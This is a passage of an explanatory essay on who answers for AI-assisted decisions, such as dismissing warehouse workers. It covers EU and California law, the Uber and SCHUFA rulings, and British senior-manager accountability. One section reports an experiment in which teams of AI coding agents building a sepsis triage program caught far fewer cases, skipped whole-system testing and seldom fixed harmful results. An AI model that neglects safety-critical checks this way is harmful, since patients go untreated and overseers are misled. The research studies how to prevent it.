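There are exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. An employer would struggle to show that automatic dismissal is necessary when a manager could do the job, and regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse consent. Even where the contract or consent exception applies, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The limits are tighter for health data, which could matter to the man with cancer. (Britain replaced its copy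 of Article 22 in 2025 with a looser rule that generally allows automated decisions with similar safeguards, but it kept tighter limits for health data.)

Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company can use the loophole Wagner described and argue that a person's approval takes a decision outside the article.

#### When a score is already the decision

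In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for a credit agency to argue that only the lender makes a decision. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a low score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it explained its method in general terms but kept the weights secret, and argued that only the bank had made a decision.

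The court disagreed and held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if somebody else "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, the agency would not have owed the woman an explanation because it hadn't made the decision, and the bank could not have given her one because it didn't know how the score worked.

The warehouse firm buys its ranking software from a supplier, so its situation is close to the one in the ruling. If the supplier calculates the scores and the manager nearly always dismisses whoever scores lowest, the score may count as the decision even though she signs every dismissal letter. The ruling's application is less clear when an employer runs the software itself. A court would then probably ask how much the manager really contributed.

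California allows an employer to rely primarily on a score if somebody corroborates it. But in Europe, relying that heavily on a score may turn the score itself into an automated decision, which is unlawful unless an exception applies.

In a second ruling, on the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria in February 2025, the court held that a person subject to such a decision can ask for the procedure and principles the company actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula isn't enough. It suggested that a company could instead explain how far different data would have changed the result. C could then learn that she would have kept her job with an output of 85 instead of 70. This is more than SB 947 offers her, though the company would still not have to defend the weight it gave to hardship.

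#### Uber and Ola

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on several drivers whom Uber had removed from its app for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this. The appeal court found that Uber had not shown that the reviewers' role was much more than symbolic, because the company had not explained what they knew or what qualified them to judge.

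A ruling on the same day about Ola, another taxi app, dealt with access to data rather than dismissals. The court ordered Ola to tell drivers more about automated processes such as the scoring it used to estimate how likely they were to commit fraud.

The Uber ruling is a good example of accountability in Bovens's sense, because the court required more than a statement that a review had taken place.

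In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million because, between 2018 and 2022, its systems had automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings and had permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* adds that Uber had told drivers too little about these decisions and has since stopped the violations. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said the decisions "should first have been reviewed by a human", according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026).

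Uber has appealed the fine. It told Reuters that its policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). No court has yet given a final ruling.

A penalty of that size gives a large company a much stronger reason to comply than $500 does. But it was slow to arrive. *Automated decisions* (2026), from CNIL, the French regulator that first received the case, dates the original complaint to 2020. The drivers don't receive the fine and would have to claim compensation separately.

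### The Platform Work Directive

A newer EU law, the Platform Work Directive of 2024, removes the argument about "solely" for people who work through apps. It requires a human being to take any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract, and it protects the self-employed as well as employees.

The platform must also employ enough people to oversee its systems. They need the competence, training and authority to override a decision, and the platform must not punish them for doing so. These requirements are close to the conditions under which a person who signs off on a decision has actually made it. SB 947 has no similar requirements.

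When a worker loses her account, the platform must give her written reasons. She can discuss them with a contact person and request a review, and the platform must reply to the request within two weeks. If the decision violated her rights, the platform must correct it or compensate her.

Reviews of this kind could change many outcomes. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. The figures are self-reported and may not hold in Europe, but an employer whose managers wrongly dismissed people that often would be in serious trouble.

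Member states had until 2 December 2026 to turn the directive into national law. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, reported the next day that only four had done so. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*, lists them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans. Bulgaria, the Czech Republic and Sweden had put parts of the directive into effect, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws on platform workers' employment status. Simet and Bacciarelli count eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not even published a draft.

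A directive generally doesn't give a worker rights against a private company until her country passes a law to implement it, so a courier in Berlin whose app dismisses her this week still has to rely on Article 22. The warehouse workers would have to rely on it anyway, since the directive covers only digital platforms.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers ordinary employers too. It classes AI systems as high-risk if their makers intend them for purposes such as recruiting, promoting, dismissing or monitoring workers. Amendments in 2026 postponed the duties for these systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

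Some of these duties fall on the supplier, which has to design the system so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and remain aware of automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey's findings suggest, however, that awareness of the bias may not achieve much on its own.

The employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also tell workers and their representatives before it uses such a system at work, and tell people when it uses one to make or help make decisions about them.

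These are duties to oversee a system, not to make each decision. The warehouse firm might comply by appointing a well-trained specialist to watch for faults in the ranking across all its depots, even if she never opened the file of anybody it dismissed. She might notice that the software was counting medical leave, which a depot manager with forty files could miss, but she couldn't tell packer C why the firm had dismissed her.

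Under a separate provision of the Act, someone seriously affected by a decision based on a high-risk system can ask the employer for a clear explanation of the system's role and of the "main elements of the decision". On paper, this is the most useful right that any of these laws gives the man with cancer. How useful it is in practice depends on whether the weight given to absence counts as a main element, which courts have yet to decide.

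Managers who use ChatGPT to help decide whom to dismiss are using it for a purpose OpenAI doesn't sell it for. Under the Act, a company that puts a general system to a high-risk use like this can take on the supplier's duties as well as its own. Few personnel departments could meet the supplier's duties, and some may not know that they need to.

### The four laws compared

| Law | What triggers it | What a person must do | Who must be told | Who can take action |
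|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 947 (from July 2027) | Discipline or dismissal based primarily on a system's output | Corroborate the output, if necessary from the same data | The employee, at the time of the decision | The labor commissioner and public prosecutors |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A significant decision based solely on automated processing | Play a real part, or intervene on request where an exception applies | The person affected, including about the logic involved | The person, through a regulator or a court |
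| Platform Work Directive | Restricting, suspending or ending a platform worker's account or contract | Make the decision, and review it on request | Workers and their representatives, with written reasons for the worker affected | The worker, under national law |
| AI Act (from December 2027 for these systems) | Use of a high-risk system at work | Oversee the system, with training and authority | Workers and their representatives before use, and the people it affects | National authorities, to which anyone can complain |

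Suppose the warehouse manager approved all forty names in an afternoon without opening a file. In Sacramento, the firm would have broken SB 947, but the man with cancer would have to persuade an official to take up his case. In Rotterdam, he could go to court himself and argue, as the Uber drivers did, that the manager's approval was only symbolic.

If she had spent ten minutes on each file, looked only at the absence records and agreed with the software every time, the firm would probably have complied with the law in Sacramento. The result would be uncertain in Rotterdam, because her review would be more than symbolic but would still rely heavily on the score. Neither law would clearly require her to consider whether illness should count.

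Discrimination law sometimes restricts the criteria an automated system can use. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's ranking system was unlawful. According to Simet and Bacciarelli, the system gave riders less access to shifts when they missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike. The court objected to how the system treated these absences, so having a manager confirm each rider's score would not have made it lawful.

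### Decisions these laws don't reach

All four laws protect individuals from decisions about them. That makes sense for privacy and employment law, which developed to deal with wrongs done to particular people. But it means the laws don't cover most of a company's decisions about values.

Somebody has to decide to cut forty warehouse jobs before anyone ranks the workers. An AI system could recommend that number, and the directors could adopt it without discussion. SB 947 would not apply to the decision to cut forty jobs, though it would apply to the choice of which workers lose them if redundancy counts as termination.

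Newsom signed a second bill, SB 951, on the same day, and it comes a little closer. When AI or other automation is a substantial cause of a mass layoff, the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), requires the employer's notice to state how many jobs are being cut for that reason, which tasks the technology will take over and what type of technology it is. An earlier version would also have given the workers first bid on other jobs at the company and protected them from dismissal without good cause during the notice period, according to the California Legislature's *SB 951*.

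The final law would not have covered the warehouse, because a mass layoff means at least 50 employees losing their jobs within 30 days. Its extra reporting requirement also depends on whether technology is replacing the workers, not on how the decision was made. A company whose directors dismissed 200 people on a chatbot's advice would have nothing extra to report unless technology was also taking over the work.

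The European Collective Redundancies Directive of 1998 does more, though it doesn't mention AI. An employer planning large-scale redundancies must consult workers' representatives about ways to avoid them or reduce their number, and must give its reasons and the criteria it proposes for choosing people. Forty dismissals at a site with 400 workers would trigger this duty. The representatives can't veto the cuts, and the directors could have taken their reasons from an AI system. But before anybody loses a job, a person from the company has to present those reasons to people entitled to question them.

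Customers and the public have no equivalent. If the pharmacy chain closes its village branch because an AI system recommended it, the villagers lose something important, but the chain hasn't used their personal data to make a decision about any of them. If the camera maker's directors ask a chatbot whether to accept the government's order and follow the chatbot's advice, none of the four laws applies. Only the directors' duties still apply, and the protesters whom the cameras identify can't enforce them.

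Legislators can reserve some decisions for people. Another bill that Newsom signed in September, AB 1979, requires licensed health professionals to remain the decision-makers in clinical practice, according to the California Federation of Labor Unions. A similar law could require human directors to decide on mass redundancies or on a company's purpose. Defining a breach would be hard, though. Directors who adopted a chatbot's mission statement in five minutes might not have decided on it themselves, as they would have after a day of argument, but the board's records would show a unanimous vote in either case.

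## Arrangements inside a company that keep someone answerable

Directors who adopt a chatbot's mission statement after five minutes probably break no law, but their company could have its own rules requiring them to defend it. Several writers have proposed such rules, and British banks have worked under a version of them since 2016. Bovens's definition lets us compare these rules by who has to explain a decision, to whom, and what can happen if the explanation is poor.

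### Questions for the board

Hoque proposes three steps in Fast Company. The first is to treat philosophical literacy as a skill the board needs, like financial expertise. The board needn't appoint a philosopher, but someone in the boardroom has to ask what the company owes its employees beyond a salary, or which uses of its products it won't accept. That might improve the pharmacy chain's discussion of its village branch, but it doesn't require anyone to explain what the company decides.

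In the second step, before the board approves a major AI tool, it asks for a brief statement of what the tool optimises for, which trade-offs it treats as acceptable and whose values shaped its default settings. The executive who wants the tool has to explain it to the board, which can refuse the purchase. At the warehouse, the statement would have to disclose that the ranking counts parcels per hour and ignores length of service. The executive may not know what trade-offs a language model makes, though, so the board should also ask for tests on invented workers.

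The third step is a yearly review. The board takes one basic question, such as what the company would refuse to do even under financial pressure, and compares its answer with the tools, partnerships and processes the company has adopted in the past 12 months. The camera maker's directors might say that they would never help a government identify protesters, and then find that their sales software has been listing such governments as its best prospects. That would be worth knowing, but the directors would be answering only to themselves, and nothing would happen if they decided to accept the discrepancy. Publishing the question, the answer and any discrepancies would at least let staff and customers hold the directors to their answer. Hoque reports no trial of any of the three steps.

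### Managers who can refuse

A board meets only a few times a year, so most of the questioning has to happen lower down. In their IMD article, Hoque and his partners want companies to give middle managers real authority to override a system and protected time to think. They also want managers assessed on the quality of their decisions and their willingness to raise problems, as well as on speed. The article lists assessment as one measure among several, but it matters most for accountability. Time and authority allow a manager to have reasons for her decisions, and an appraisal gives her someone to explain them to, who can reward her or mark her down for them.

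Some evidence suggests that this kind of pressure works. According to RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025), study participants showed less automation bias when researchers made them accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Accuracy has no clear meaning when a manager weighs hardship against output, so the finding mainly supports making her answer for errors, such as medical leave recorded as absence. The IMD steps also give the man back from cancer treatment nobody to question, though he might benefit from a more careful manager.

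Hill divides his remedies for lost caveats into boundary setting, interpretive challenge, reliance calibration, and authorisation with answerability. Only the last creates accountability in Bovens's sense, because it requires whoever approves a decision to answer to a forum entitled to question her. The others (limits on the use of AI outputs, independent challenge, and trust based on a source's record) help her give that forum a worthwhile answer. Hill doesn't specify who should sit in the forum or what it could do to her, and he presents the scheme as untested. When a system is too opaque for anyone to account properly for its output, he suggests limiting the decision or making it easier to reverse, instead of producing more documents. A firm that couldn't explain its ranking might use it to offer extra training, which does little harm if the ranking is wrong, but not to decide dismissals.

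### Named responsibility in British finance

The UK's Senior Managers regime comes closest to a working model. A parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that top bankers avoided accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions, which is Bovens's problem of many hands. The regime tries to prevent this by settling who answers for what before anything goes wrong.

Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which sets out the part of the business she answers for. If the firm breaks a regulatory rule in that area and she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it, the regulators can take action against her personally, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. She has to explain herself to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) or the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which can fine or ban her.

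Public penalties have been rare. In 2018 the regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter. A case closer to the problem of AI came in 2023, when the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 over the bank's move to a new computer system, which had left many customers unable to use their accounts. He had relied on a supplier's assurances that it was ready without making sure that the bank checked them properly. A personnel director who took a supplier's word that its ranking ignored medical leave would have made much the same mistake. The regulators had already fined TSB itself £48.65 million, so holding an individual responsible didn't excuse the company.

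The small number of penalties could mean that managers have become more careful, or that regulators seldom pursue careless ones. The PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) describes the regime as widely credited with making financial firms safer, but the PRA helps to run the regime, and a good reputation is weaker evidence than a comparison with firms outside it.

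#### What the regulators have said about AI

*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), which Sheldon Mills led for the FCA, drew on 140 written submissions and describes five roles a person can have when working with AI. An operator, collaborator or consultant still makes the decision, with varying amounts of help from AI. An approver authorises actions that AI has prepared, and an observer only monitors the results. Mills found that the existing accountability regime works well for the first three roles and comes under strain in the last two. A manager who signs a redundancy list that software drew up is an approver. No firm asked for a different model of accountability, but many were unsure how to comply with the existing one.

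Much of the uncertainty is about what counts as "reasonable steps". The law firm Addleshaw Goddard imagines a senior manager who approves an AI tool that did well in tests, after being advised that it will sometimes behave unexpectedly. Decisions that took a month now take two days, and 95% of customers get the same result as before. The tool fails the other 5% badly. The firm sees strong arguments that she isn't personally culpable, but thinks the point is open to dispute. Even if she deserves no punishment, the regime can still require her to explain why she thought the risk was acceptable, and for which customers.

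She probably couldn't pass the question to the head of technology. The regulators have declined to create a separate senior role for AI, and Addleshaw Goddard thinks each senior manager may have to answer for the AI used in her own area. That is sensible, because the person in charge of insurance claims is more likely than a technologist to know how wrongly refusing a claim affects a customer.

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA to explain, by the end of the year, what it expects of senior managers when AI causes harm. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October, gives examples of good and poor practice. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, says in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that it sheds little light on what the regulator expects. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that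 in November the FCA reminded firms using AI agents that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers. Firms and their senior managers therefore clearly have to explain themselves, but the standard their explanations must meet is much less clear. Enforcement may clarify that standard, and lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* expect action over problems the FCA found at more than 200 firms.

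The regime covers breaches of financial regulation. If a bank's personnel director lawfully valued speed over long service when choosing whom to dismiss, she wouldn't have to explain that choice to the FCA, and the people she dismissed couldn't use the regime to question her. Other companies could copy the statement of responsibilities, but they would have to create their own forum for questioning managers.

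### One lead or shared responsibility

Naming one person makes sense only if it works better than telling everybody to take care. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested something similar on teams of AI agents. In the main experiment, a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents, which had to build a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to trade lives against money. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating even 27 of them at $4,000 each, while discharging everybody else at $500, costs an average of $1,445 per patient.

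Teams caught fewer cases than a single agent running on the same model. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, and about 35 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 and 5 for two weaker models. Agents in teams tended to stick to their own part of the program. Teams were less likely to test the whole program on real data or to try to fix a harmful result when they found one. These differences in behaviour accounted statistically for 84% of the gap.

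The researchers then changed how the teams worked. The table shows the average improvement over an ordinary team, after allowing for which model the agents used.

| Change | Extra sepsis cases caught (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A shared group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) |
| A written safety specification | 15.2 |
| One agent named as safety lead | 26.4 |
| A safety lead and a written specification | 31.8 |
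| A single agent in place of the team | 24.1 |

Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not reliably help either, and neither did requiring agents to report concerns to the manager. The safety lead had the job of checking the whole system and permission to change any part of it.

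The results were less clear in a second task, where a news recommender traded off misinformation against page views. A lead alone helped only some models, but a lead with a written specification was again the most reliable arrangement. In a third task, writing consulting proposals, an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command raised the ethics score of Claude Opus 4.1's teams above the single agent's.

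The idea that people feel less responsible in a group comes from research on people. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, students heard what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else could hear, 85% reported it before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. So if a firm makes everyone responsible for fair redundancies, it is plausible that nobody will check the absence data.

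The remedy is less certain to carry over to human staff than the problem is. Unlike an AI safety lead, a human one may have friends among the coders and a boss who will remember that she held up the project, so she may say nothing. She can also lose her job, which might make her more careful or only more defensive. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and none of the agents had to justify its choices to a forum that could impose consequences. Their experiments therefore support giving one person the duty and the power to look at the whole decision, but they didn't test whether holding that person to account improves the decision.

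### A procedure for forty redundancies

The distribution firm could combine several of these ideas before it chooses the forty warehouse workers:

| Step | Who must explain | To whom | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board sets and publishes the criteria and weights | The directors | Workers and their representatives | Public criticism, or a change before the ranking runs |
| A named executive owns the data and the software | The personnel director | The board | She loses her bonus or her post |
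| A manager reviews the ranking and records every departure from it | The warehouse manager | The personnel director | A corrected list, and a better or worse appraisal |
| Workers on the provisional list put questions to a reviewer | The reviewer | The worker | The worker keeps the job, or takes the written answer to a tribunal |

The board should set the weights after the year's figures are complete, so that packers can't neglect other work to improve their scores, but before anybody runs the software, so that the directors can't target particular people. It can test different weights on invented workers. It should then publish its reasons along with the numbers.

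The warehouse manager reads the files of the forty and of the people just above the cutoff. Suppose she takes three names off and records that all three had been on medical leave. The personnel director, who reads such changes together, should recognise a fault in the data rather than three separate exceptions. The director then stops the round, corrects the absence figures and runs the ranking again.

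If both of them miss it, the man back from cancer treatment gets a provisional notice with his score and the factors behind it. He has ten working days to question the reviewer, perhaps an operations director from another site who had no part in drawing up the list. The reviewer finds that he spent his 120 days of absence in treatment and takes him off the list. She must be able to do this without naming someone to take his place on it, or every successful appeal would lead to someone else's dismissal. The firm makes 39 people redundant, and the personnel director has to explain to the board why the software was still counting medical leave.

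Packer C, from the three-worker example, asks the harder question of why hardship had a weight of 0.2 and not 0.5. The reviewer can't use a different weight for C alone, but can make an exception for something the board hadn't considered. If C's case is the kind the board had in mind, the reviewer gives her the board's recorded reasons, and a director meets her representative to defend them. C may still think the reasons are bad, but she has heard them from the people who made the value judgement, which SB 947 doesn't guarantee.

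These arrangements put the least pressure on directors, because workers can't remove them and a company can drop its own procedure as soon as it becomes inconvenient. Writing the procedure into a union agreement or employment contracts could make it enforceable.

Nobody appears to have tested these arrangements together. The evidence on automation bias gives some support for making managers answer for errors, and the evidence from the AI teams gives some support for a lead with power over the whole process. No comparable experiment supports the right to question a reviewer, but the firm could try it at half its sites and count the mistakes it uncovers.

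### Cost, delay and blame

In the earlier invented figures, a manager's time cost £400 per decision, or £16,000 for forty. If 15 workers asked for a review at the same cost, that would add £6,000. If each job costs the firm £30,000 a year, the £22,000 total is less than 2% of what the firm saves in the first year. Testing the software and the board's time would add to this, but probably not enough to change the conclusion. A shop with six staff couldn't afford a separate reviewer, but its owner could still write down her reasons and listen to the person she means to dismiss.

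British experience suggests that the administrative burden of these arrangements grows over time. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation Response* sets out an aim, shared with both regulators, to cut the regime's regulatory burden by 50% while keeping individual accountability robust. One planned change would take the requirement to recertify certain staff every year out of primary legislation. If the government is right that it can halve the burden without weakening accountability, much of the paperwork added little accountability. A company copying the regime should start with the named person and the forum, and add forms only when somebody needs them.

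Delay is a fair objection in some cases. Cheek might call the reviewer a bottleneck, though ten working days is short compared with most notice periods. The wait would be unpleasant for people on a provisional list, and a firm about to run out of money might not be able to wait. Hill accepts that endless challenge can itself do harm, so each step needs a deadline. Case-by-case review is impossible for a delivery app that allocates work every few seconds, so somebody would instead have to answer for the policy and for how complaints are handled.

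A manager could also write "meets the criteria" beside forty names. The personnel director can catch this by asking whether the reason given for one person would fit anyone else on the list. It is harder to catch a board that has an assistant, or a chatbot, write plausible reasons for weights it never discussed. The best protection is probably to require the board to defend those weights to workers' representatives in person, without a script.

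The most serious objection to naming an executive is that she will become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a system she has little control over. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the Treasury Committee heard that some senior managers struggled to assess the risks of complex and opaque AI tools. Naming such a manager in a document doesn't help her understand the tool. Hill thinks people should be answerable in proportion to their influence and control. The personnel director's statement of responsibilities should therefore also record what she doesn't answer for, including the number of jobs to cut and the weights, which are the board's responsibility. She needs the power to reject the software or postpone the round, and the board should have to put any decision to overrule her in writing. If the board insists on a date that leaves no time for testing, the directors have to answer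 for the untested list.
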